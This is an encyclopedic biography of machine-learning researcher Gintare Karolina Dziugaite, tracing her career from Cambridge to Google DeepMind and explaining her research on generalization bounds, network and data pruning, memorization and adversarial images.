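# Gintare Karolina Dziugaite: career and research from Cambridge to Google DeepMind

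## Education, posts and main collaborators

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite is a machine-learning researcher who studies why neural networks do well on examples outside their training data, how much of a network or its training data can be discarded, and how to remove something a trained network has learned. She works in Toronto as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is also an adjunct professor in the School of Computer Science at McGill University and an associate industry member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal. Mila's *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* page listed these posts on 7 November 2026.

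A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand possible labels. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large network has millions or billions of them. Training means finding good values for the weights, and the standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Starting from random weights, SGD takes a small random batch of examples with known answers, measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss), and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this with the next batch. Each update is w_new = w_old − ηg, where g is the gradient on the batch and η sets the step size.

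Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. A low training error is weak evidence that the network works well, because SGD fitted the weights to those examples and a big enough network can memorize the answers. Test error is the same measure on examples from the same source that were not used in training, so it estimates how the network will do on new data. A network generalizes if its test error is low, and it has overfitted if its training error is low but its test error is high.

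### Warwick, Cambridge and two early papers

Dziugaite studied mathematics at the University of Warwick and then took Part III in Mathematics at Cambridge, a one-year course that leads to a Master of Advanced Study. Her first research experience was a summer internship in computational neuroscience with Wei Ji Ma. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), she recalls that Ma took her on straight after her first degree and encouraged her to apply for a PhD. She then moved into machine learning at Cambridge's Department of Engineering under Zoubin Ghahramani, whom she credits with quickly steering her towards projects that led to publications.

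In one of these, *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) trained a network to turn random noise into pictures resembling those in a given collection. The hard part is judging whether the generated pictures, taken together, match the real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had used a second network for this, a discriminator that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while the first network, the generator, learns to fool it. The two have to improve together, so Goodfellow and colleagues took two training steps on the discriminator for each one on the generator, though nobody knew how sensitive that balance was.

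Dziugaite and her co-authors replaced the discriminator with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistic that Arthur Gretton and colleagues had used to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Take a family of functions, average each one over the real data and over the generated data, and find the largest difference that any of them shows. For a well-chosen family this maximum needs no search, because its square is

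MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

Here X and X′ are independent real examples, Y and Y′ are generated ones, E is an average, and k is a kernel, a function that scores how alike two examples are. With a common choice of kernel, the formula equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. So one can estimate its value from samples and reduce it by gradient descent, without training an opponent.

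On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method scored a mean log density of 315 on held-out digits, against 225 for adversarial nets (higher is better), though the digits it generated had visible flaws. Dziugaite and colleagues gave two reasons for caution about this comparison. The score rests on a density estimate that works badly for high-dimensional data such as images, and that estimate is closely related to the quantity their method minimizes. The theory may prove more durable. They proved that, under conditions on the complexity of the generators, the network that minimizes the estimated discrepancy comes close to the best one available once there is enough data. Yujia Li, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel independently proposed the same training objective.

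The next year the same three people studied adversarial images, which are photographs with a change too slight for a person to notice, computed so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) began by observing that nearly all image collections consist of JPG files. A computed perturbation will almost certainly push a picture outside the set of images that JPG compression can produce, so saving it as a JPG again might remove the perturbation.

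They tried this on OverFeat, an image classifier with a thousand categories, changing each pixel by 1, 5 or 10 parts in 255 in whichever direction raised the loss. On unaltered images, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. The smallest perturbation cut that label's average probability to below 0.15, and recompression raised it to just over 0.4. The network labelled one photograph of an agama lizard "agama" with probability 0.99, then "rock crab" with probability 0.93 after the perturbation, and "agama" again with probability 0.96 after recompression. Recompression barely helped with perturbations of 5 and 10 parts in 255, although even these were hard for an untrained eye to see.

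As a control, Dziugaite and her coauthors took the changes that compression makes to each picture, shuffled them randomly across the pixels and added them back. The pictures stayed adversarial, so the repair depends on the structure of the compression, and arbitrary noise would not work. The researchers did not know why compression worked on small perturbations, and they called it "far from a solution" as a defence.

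### The turn to generalization

Dziugaite began working on generalization, a subject that runs through the rest of her career, during a stay in Berkeley in the winter of 2017, according to an older version of Mila's *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* page. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing was running a program there on the foundations of machine learning. She writes in her thesis that she did or began much of its research there as a visiting student. The first result, with Roy in 2017, was a guarantee on the error of a network with far more weights than training examples, and it was tight enough to be informative. It used PAC-Bayes, a family of bounds for predictors with some randomness in their weights.

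The thesis, subtitled *PAC-Bayes, Flat Minima, and Generative Models*, is dated December 2018, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* page gives 2019 as the year of the degree. The thesis combines three papers with Roy on generalization and the 2015 paper on generating images, but does not include the JPG study. It opens with the problem that SGD reliably finds weights with low test error in some applications but rapidly overfits in others. Practitioners choose and tune their methods from experience because no complete theory predicts which will happen. Dziugaite wanted to explain when a learning algorithm will work, and to design better ones that come with a proof.

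Dziugaite says that the core ideas grew out of discussions with Ghahramani and Roy, and that all three share the credit. She says she did the theoretical and empirical work herself, except for one group of results that she derived with Roy.

### Element AI and ServiceNow

Dziugaite joined Element AI around the time she was finishing her thesis, most likely in 2018. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had co-founded the Montreal company in 2016. When Roy (2017) presented his joint work with Dziugaite in *Deep Neural Networks* in December 2017, he listed her under Cambridge alone. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, lists her under both Cambridge and Element AI, but that byline comes from a revision of April 2019, so it only shows that she had joined by then. However, ServiceNow, the American software company that later bought Element AI,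 has a *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* page whose list of her papers starts with this one from 2018.

At Element AI she led the Trustworthy AI program. One concern of such work is explaining why a model made a given prediction. *RelatIF* (2020), which she co-wrote, does this by pointing to training examples. An older method, influence functions, estimates how much the loss on a test case would change if a given training example counted for more or less. But the examples with the largest influence tend to be atypical or misclassified ones that affect the whole model and have no particular connection with the test case. Relative influence weighs an example's effect on the one prediction against its effect on the model overall, and the examples it picks out look more specific to the test case.

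The paper suggests that users would find those examples more convincing, but leaves the large user study that could settle the question to future work. It also acknowledges that a data scientist looking for bad records might well want to see both lists, since odd examples are useful for that task.

The other papers on ServiceNow's list are on PAC-Bayes bounds and sparse networks, so she continued to do basic research at the company. While working there, she returned to the Simons Institute as a fellow in summer 2019 for a program on the foundations of deep learning. In spring 2020 she took part in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning* in Princeton. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University led the year, which had eighteen members each term. Roy was there in the same term as Dziugaite.

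### Google

Dziugaite moved to Google in 2021, probably after the spring. The notice for her online Cambridge seminar on 13 April, *Progress Towards Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Dziugaite, 2021), still lists her at Element AI. According to a footnote in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021), she did the work while at ServiceNow and it was "finalized at Google Brain", Google's deep-learning research group. The footnote is in a corrected version from 2023, so the date of the move is slightly uncertain, but the paper first appeared at a conference at the end of 2021.

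By 2023 Dziugaite also had posts at McGill and Mila. The speaker biography published that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists both alongside her job as a senior research scientist at Google Brain in Toronto. Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based laboratory, the same year to form Google DeepMind, where she has worked since.

Two papers from 2026 list slightly different affiliations for her. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) lists her under McGill, Mila and Google DeepMind, with a Google address for correspondence. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, May 2026) lists her under Mila only, which does not show that she had left Google. None of its many authors appears under Google, and two have no affiliation at all. She was also listed only under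 Mila on the earlier Data Diet paper, where the footnote and a Google e-mail address show that she was at Google. Mila still listed her at Google DeepMind in November, six months after *Position*.

### Collaborators

Daniel Roy, a professor of statistics at the University of Toronto and a member of the Vector Institute, the city's AI institute, co-wrote Dziugaite's first papers in 2015. He was still a co-author in February 2026, and by then he too had a Google DeepMind affiliation. She has done most of her work on the theory of generalization with him. Mahdi Haghifam has worked with both of them on generalization, using information theory to study how much a trained model reveals about its particular training examples. Idan Attias and Roi Livni joined the three for a 2024 paper on how that quantity relates to memorization.

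Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task by itself. They worked with Dziugaite and Roy to find out when this holds for larger networks. Carbin has since worked with her on what language models lose when they are made smaller. Surya Ganguli of Stanford University and Mansheej Paul, then also at Stanford, worked with her on which training examples a network can do without, the subject of the Data Diet paper.

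Her most recent group of collaborators works on unlearning, the removal of chosen data or behaviour from a trained model. The most frequent is Eleni Triantafillou, a colleague at Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the report on the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The February 2026 paper on removing toxic language from language models brought together collaborators from McGill, Mila and Google DeepMind, where Dziugaite holds posts. Its first author, Nazanin Mohammadi Sepahvand, is at McGill and Mila, and its other authors include Doina Precup, who is also affiliated with all three institutions, and Hugo Larochelle of Mila.

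## Generalization: bounding a network's error on new data

The older way to prove that a classifier will do well on new data is to show that it comes from a family of classifiers that is small compared with the training set. A low training error is then unlikely to be luck, whichever member of the family the training produces. The usual measure of the family's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights, so a bound of this kind needs more training examples than weights. The version of MNIST that Dziugaite used has 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so a first layer of just 72 units already has more weights (56,448) than there are images.

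In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with random ones, and SGD still brought the training error close to zero with only modestly more computation. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks must have memorized them. Yet the same kind of network has a low test error when trained on the real labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture must hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than the error of random guessing, which is the best possible with random labels. An explanation of the low test error therefore has to use a property of the data or of the particular weights that SGD finds.

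### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Maurer proved a convenient version in 2004, and Dziugaite and Roy built on it in their 2018 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

kl(training error || true error) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

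The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance one accepts that the bound fails.
- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that one fixes without looking at the training examples.
- Q, the posterior, is the distribution that the network actually uses. The bound holds for every Q at once, so one may choose Q after seeing the data.
- The training error and the true error (the expected error on new examples) are both averages over weights drawn from Q.
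- KL(Q||P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as Q moves away from P.
- kl(a||b) is the same divergence between two biased coins, a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose m = 55,000, KL(Q||P) = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and the training error is 0.03. The logarithm is about 9.1, so the right-hand side is 5,009.1/55,000, or about 0.091. The true error can then be no larger than the largest b for which kl(0.03||b) ≤ 0.091, and a numerical search gives b ≈ 0.16. Nearly all of the gap between 0.03 and 0.16 comes from the divergence, since with KL(Q||P) = 0 the same calculation gives about 0.033. A tight bound therefore requires a Q that makes few mistakes on the training set and is still close to a P chosen without seeing that set.

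### The 2017 result

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found such distributions for networks with up to 2.4 million weights. They turned MNIST into a two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, and trained six networks on it with SGD. They hypothesized that SGD finds a good solution only where a large surrounding region of weights does almost as well, called a flat minimum. A wide Q with a low training error would be evidence of one.

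For Q they used a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight, starting from the SGD solution. P was also normal, with one variance for all weights, and they centred it on SGD's random initial weights. The divergence grows with the squared distance between the two centres, so this choice penalizes the weights only for moving away from their initial values.

They then ran gradient descent again, this time to minimize an upper limit on the PAC-Bayes bound. Each step drew weights from Q, measured the loss on the training images, and adjusted the means and variances to reduce that loss plus a penalty for Q's divergence from P. Larger variances bring Q closer to P but cause more mistakes, so the procedure balances the two. After 200,000 steps, they drew 150,000 sets of weights from Q to estimate its training error and computed a bound that holds with probability 0.965.

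| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error of the SGD network | Test error of the randomized network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
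| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | vacuous |

The bounds are about five or six times the randomized networks' test errors, but guessing would give an error of 0.5, and the best known upper limits on these networks' VC dimensions run from 26 million to 187 million. In the last row, where the labels are random, the divergence rises from a few thousand to about 201,000 and the bound becomes vacuous, as it should.

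Dziugaite and Roy suspected that symmetries account for some of the bound's looseness, because many settings of the weights compute the same function but the divergence still treats them as different. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper, examines whether one such symmetry, invariance to rescaling, can be used to tighten such bounds.

Testing these networks on held-out images is enough to measure how well they do, and it gives an upper limit of around 0.03 on their error. A PAC-Bayes bound is meant to explain why the error is low. The main objection to it as an explanation is that it covers a different network from the one people use. It limits the average error of a network that redraws its weights for every prediction, whereas SGD returns one fixed set of weights. In the 2017 experiments, the SGD solution stayed well inside the region that Q covers, but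 a region with low average error can still contain a set of weights with high error. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged this gap and thought that closing it might require additional structure.

### Letting the data choose the prior

P is far from Q mostly because one has to choose P without looking at the training examples. The theorem lets P depend on the distribution that the examples come from, but nobody knows that distribution. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy proved that P may depend on the training examples themselves if the procedure for choosing it is differentially private, meaning that replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Such a P can reflect the general pattern in the data but hardly any single example. The right-hand side of the bound then has a slightly larger logarithm and two additional terms, ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)).

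With the m and δ of the worked example, those terms add less than 0.006 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 they add about 0.5, which would put the bound near 0.47 even if the divergence were zero. So ε has to be small, but private procedures with a small ε are hard to run on neural networks. To avoid this difficulty, Dziugaite and Roy proved that P need only be close to a private choice. Under suitable assumptions, this lets one pick P's centre with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD with added noise.

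A more direct method is to split the data, train P on one part and compute the bound on the other, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes. In the bound, m is then the size of the second part only, but the network can still learn from all the examples. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues proved that a P trained this way can give a tighter bound than the best P that someone who knew the true distribution could fix in advance. Their comparison uses a simpler bound in which the divergence enters linearly. In one problem with 100 training examples, even the best P fixed in advance gives a vacuous bound, while a P that uses the first 24 examples lowers the bound to about 0.15. The learning algorithm in this problem takes smaller and smaller steps, so noise in the early examples has an outsized effect on the final weights, and a P trained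 on those examples can account for it.

On MNIST, Dziugaite and colleagues obtained a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound. The new bound is for a Q centred exactly on the weights that SGD learned, whereas the 2017 procedure could move the centre. This answers part of the objection to the earlier result, but Q is still a distribution, and they could not yet give a bound for the fixed network.

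### The dispute over uniform convergence

Most other bounds for neural networks rely on uniform convergence. These proofs show that training error and true error are close for every classifier in some class at once, and then that the learned classifier belongs to that class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) cast doubt on whether this approach can fully explain why large networks generalize. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, they proved that it fails in some settings, whatever class is chosen.

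They first trained a five-layer network on MNIST with a batch size of one. Its test error fell roughly in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while two leading bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. These bounds depend on the size of the weights and how far they are from their initial values, both of which grow with more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof uses a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input carry the label, and a great many others are pure noise. Training gets the weights on the informative coordinates right, but it also adds up the noise from the training examples in the remaining weights. This barely affects accuracy on a new example, whose noise is unrelated. But if the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered set is as probable as the original, so a uniform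 bound cannot exclude it as an unlikely sample. Even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with a true error below some tiny ε, the bound is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same settings. They conjectured that bounds for randomized or compressed networks, including the 2017 bound, may succeed because the modification suppresses the noisy part of the weights.

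Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that the learned classifier may belong to no suitable class, and proved the same failure in two examples of their own. Their answer was to apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor g that behaves much like the learned predictor h but depends less on the training data. On average,

true(h) − train(h) = [true(h) − true(g)] + [true(g) − train(g)] + [train(g) − train(h)],

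where "true" and "train" stand for the two errors. Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket, and one can bound the others by different means.

In one example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on copies of its training examples with every bit flipped. Its true error is tiny, but it gets all of these flipped examples wrong, so uniform convergence fails. To build the surrogate, they erase some bits of each training example and average over their possible values. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, erasing 20 bits is enough for their theorem to bound the generalization error at about 0.014.

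The other example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the surrogate is the predictor that noise-free labels would give. The paper originally claimed a result under weaker conditions than those in earlier work by Bartlett and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the same conditions as that work and gives essentially the same bound.

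The two papers are compatible. Nagarajan and Kolter are right that bounds applied directly to what the algorithm returns can fail, and Negrea and colleagues show that uniform convergence can still be used as part of a proof. But that proof needs a surrogate, and Negrea and colleagues could find one in both examples because they knew exactly how the data arose, which nobody knows for photographs.

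### Testing the proposed explanations

Even a vacuous bound might help explain generalization if the quantity it depends on rises and falls with the generalization error. Jiang and colleagues had tested many such quantities, called generalization measures, in a large experiment and ranked them by average performance. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that an average can hide complete failures, and that a theory should hold under all the conditions it claims to explain.

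They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, until each fitted its training set perfectly. They then compared pairs of settings that differed in only one of width, depth, learning rate, training set size or dataset. They trained ten networks at each setting, using different random seeds, and tested whether each measure correctly predicted which setting had the larger generalization error. They discarded pairs in which the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. The study covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons.

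Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set, though some based on the size of the weights changed in the wrong direction for small, shallow networks. Most were wrong about the effect of depth most of the time. A few measures derived from PAC-Bayes and flat minima did better on depth, and almost all the failures of the one the researchers examined closely came from CIFAR-10. The measures were hard to judge on width because changing it barely altered the generalization error, so only 328 of 4,000 pairs passed the noise filter.

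A worst-case test is harsh because one bad pair out of hundreds counts as total failure. Some measures were fairly reliable on 90% of the SVHN settings. The networks were also small by the standards of the time. But the test identifies the conditions under which an explanation fails, as Dziugaite and colleagues intended.

For a seminar at Oxford on 26 February 2021, Dziugaite (2021) wrote that there was "as yet, no satisfying theory" of the conditions under which algorithms like SGD work in practice. In her abstract for the Cambridge seminar that April, she repeated this judgement and pointed to conditioning as a way to get sharper measures of generalization. Conditioning is the idea behind the information-theoretic work that followed.

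### What a model reveals about its training data

A model that depends little on its particular training examples should do about as well on new ones. Conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed in 2020, measures that dependence. The definition starts with a draw of n pairs of examples, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. CMI is the amount of information about the coin flips that someone who already has all 2n examples can get from the trained model. In symbols, it is I(A(S); U | Z̃), where A(S) is the model trained on the set S, U is the list of coin flips and Z̃ is the collection of pairs.

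CMI is zero if the model does not depend on the flips, and n bits if all of them can be determined from the model. A single memorized example can make an older measure, the mutual information between the model and its training set, very large, but each example adds at most one bit to CMI. The generalization error is at most a constant times √(CMI/n), so the bound is useful only if CMI is much smaller than n.

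Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, including Dziugaite and Roy, tested this on stochastic convex optimization in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022). In this setting, the loss on each example is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights. Theorists already know that gradient descent with n examples comes within about 1/√n of the best achievable loss, no matter how many weights there are.

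They constructed a problem in which each example is a random string of zeros and ones, so long that some positions are zero in every training example by chance. Gradient descent moves the weights at these positions further than the others, so the final weights show where they are. An unused example almost certainly has a one in at least one of these positions, so nearly every coin flip can be recovered from the weights. CMI therefore grows in proportion to n, and the bound does not shrink as n increases, while the real generalization error falls as 1/√n.

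Haghifam and colleagues proved that adding random noise to the final weights, much as the 2017 bound does, cannot hide the evidence in this problem without significantly changing the loss. If there is little enough noise to leave the loss almost unchanged, the positions remain visible. More noise changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink with n. PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in this problem. They concluded that the result casts doubt on this use of noise in deep learning, though they noted that it has produced nonvacuous bounds there. The theorem is about the worst problem in a class, and adding noise may work better on real datasets.

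That left open whether some other algorithm could be equally accurate and reveal less. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that none can. In a suitable problem with enough dimensions, any algorithm that reliably gets within ε of the best loss has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution of data. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the CMI is at least order 1/ε. The best algorithms need the same order of examples in each case, so an algorithm that uses no more data than necessary has a CMI of order n, which makes its CMI bound vacuous.

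The reason is easiest to see in their main construction, where the best weights point towards the average of the data. The algorithm can estimate that average only from its training examples, so aligning the weights with it also aligns them a little with each example. In high dimensions, an unused example does not share this alignment. The researchers used this difference to build an attack that takes the trained model and one example at a time as input. It correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training set and almost never mistakes a new example for a training example. Efficient learners therefore cannot avoid memorization in such problems, which matters for anyone who later wants to remove an example's influence.

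An algorithm with more data than it needs can avoid some of this by training on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples, which keeps CMI at that level however large n becomes. The proof also does not apply directly to neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

Attias and colleagues assumed that the observer sees the whole model. If the observer instead sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples in each pair, the resulting quantity, loss-difference CMI, is smaller and might give a better bound. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that accuracy also requires this quantity to be large for linear predictors with smooth convex losses such as the logistic loss. With the optimal number of examples, every accurate algorithm has a loss-difference CMI of order n bits on some distribution, and the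 usual bounds stay above a constant even though the generalization error falls as 1/√n.

Yueksel also traced the problem to the scaling of those bounds, which multiply the information term by the full range the losses could span, while the typical loss difference in these problems is only about ε. Rescaling by the typical difference gives a bound of the right order on average over the family of distributions. But the typical difference is already a bound of that order, and one can compute it without measuring any information.

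## Sparsity: which weights and which examples a network needs

The networks in Dziugaite's PAC-Bayes experiments had far more weights than there were training images. Engineers have long known that they can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights and recover the original accuracy with a little more training. But a pruned network trained from new random weights usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

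Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, attributed the difficulty to the starting weights. They hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from its original weights, reaches the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

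They found winning tickets with this procedure:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Set the smallest of the remaining weights (typically a fifth of them) permanently to zero. The record of which weights survive is called the mask.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Retrain the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 until it is as small as desired.

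Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds leave 21% and fifteen leave about 3.5%. Frankle and Carbin tried this on LeNet, a network for MNIST with 266,000 weights. Tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network, and accuracy stayed at or above the full network's until only 3.6% of the weights remained. They then kept the 21% mask but drew new random starting weights. This network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone does not make a winning ticket.

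The method can identify the small network only after training the large one, and it has to train again in every round. It also failed on bigger image classifiers, where the subnetworks it found were no better than random ones of the same size.

### Stability and linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for an explanation in the randomness of SGD. Two training runs that start from the same weights still see the images in different orders and with different random alterations, so they can end in different places. The researchers trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different randomness. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results, W₁ and W₂. The error barrier is

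barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where E is the error and the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst network between them has 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if the barrier was below two points. The two copies are then linearly mode connected, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to this paper.

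They tested five standard image classifiers and a heavily pruned subnetwork of each, which kept 16.8% of the weights for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. The table shows when in training each network became stable.

| Network | Dataset | Full network | Pruned subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | start | start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
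| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

When copies of the four larger networks separated at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that separated later had less time to drift apart, which might by itself explain why the barrier shrinks. To check, the researchers gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run no matter when they separated, and the barriers hardly changed.

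At these sparsities, the subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. With its weights rewound to step 0, the ResNet-50 subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above a randomly pruned one (73.1%). Rewinding to slightly later in training made the larger classifiers' subnetworks stable, and they began to match the full networks' accuracy at almost the same point. Frankle and Carbin had earlier found that their method worked on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when the learning rate was lower or rose more gradually. Those settings made the subnetworks stable from the start.

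For larger networks, then, the evidence supports a weaker hypothesis than the original, that a small trainable subnetwork exists early in training, though perhaps not at initialization. The link with stability is a correlation, and it holds over a limited range. In ResNet-20, subnetworks become stable and reach full accuracy together when between 51% and 13% of the weights remain. With more than 80% remaining, even random subnetworks match the full network's accuracy, and below 13% none do. Research on the subject continues, and *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which cites this work, examines how sensitive training is to its initial conditions.

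### Why the pruning procedure works

The procedure's success is surprising because the mask comes from the end of training and the weights come from near the beginning. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), Paul, Chen, Dziugaite and colleagues studied what the mask contributes. They pruned ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and compared each round's trained network with the next round's. At higher sparsities, the two were linearly mode connected if and only if both matched the full network's accuracy.

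They explain this geometrically. A mask defines the slice of weight space where every removed weight is zero. A good mask's slice passes through the low-error region around the previous solution. SGD can return to that region because, from a suitable rewind point, it tolerates disturbances as large as the change pruning makes to the starting weights.

The same picture explains why pruning has to be gradual. Deleting weights moves the network away from its solution, and where the error rises steeply, a large cut moves it too far for retraining to recover. A flatter region allows a larger cut. Dziugaite and Roy had also looked for flatness in their 2017 bound, as a reason for low test error. Retraining also produces a new set of small weights to remove in the next round. Continuing to train at a low learning rate does not, and pruning this way is less successful.

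However, the low-error region can bend. On ImageNet, each solution was connected to the next, but a barrier separated the earliest from the sparsest. The procedure also still takes a lot of computation, although the researchers got better results by adjusting how many weights they removed at each step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examined toy models with readable internal features and concluded that a ticket is a mask together with its initial values, which agrees with Frankle and Carbin's experiment with new random weights.

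### Dropping training examples

Training sets also contain a surplus. In the Data Diet paper, Paul and colleagues proposed two scores for deciding which examples to keep:

GraNd = E‖∇ℓ(p, y)‖ and EL2N = E‖p − y‖.

Here p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels, and y is the correct list, with a one for the true label and zeros elsewhere. ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and E is an average over training runs that start from different random weights (ten in the experiments).

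GraNd is based on how a single SGD step adds up the gradients of the examples in a batch. Leaving out an example changes the step in proportion to that example's gradient, so an example with a small gradient can have only a small effect on the loss of any other. An example with a large gradient may also have little effect, because large gradients can cancel each other. EL2N approximates GraNd with less computation and becomes accurate after a few passes through the data. With three labels and the first one correct, predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an EL2N score of about 0.12, while 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give about 1.21.

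The researchers computed the scores early in training, dropped the lowest-scoring examples and trained new networks on the rest. With EL2N, they could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and even gained slightly. For the harder CIFAR-100, they dropped a quarter, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy in one place and a 1% loss in another. Scores from one network also worked for choosing data for a different one. This matters because scoring takes ten runs of 20 passes, about as much computation as one complete run of 200, so the savings come from training several networks on the reduced set.

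Some high-scoring examples are not useful. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, many of them unrepresentative or mislabelled. When they randomized some of the labels, the best selection left out more. Very heavy pruning also failed, perhaps because the hardest images alone leave out whole kinds of picture that appear in the test set.

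They also measured error barriers separately for easy and hard examples. The barrier fell close to zero much sooner for the easy ones, so the point at which training settles depends on the examples used to measure it. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) used this idea to rank examples by another score, their loss barrier early in training, and tested a short pretraining on the low-scoring examples before pruning.

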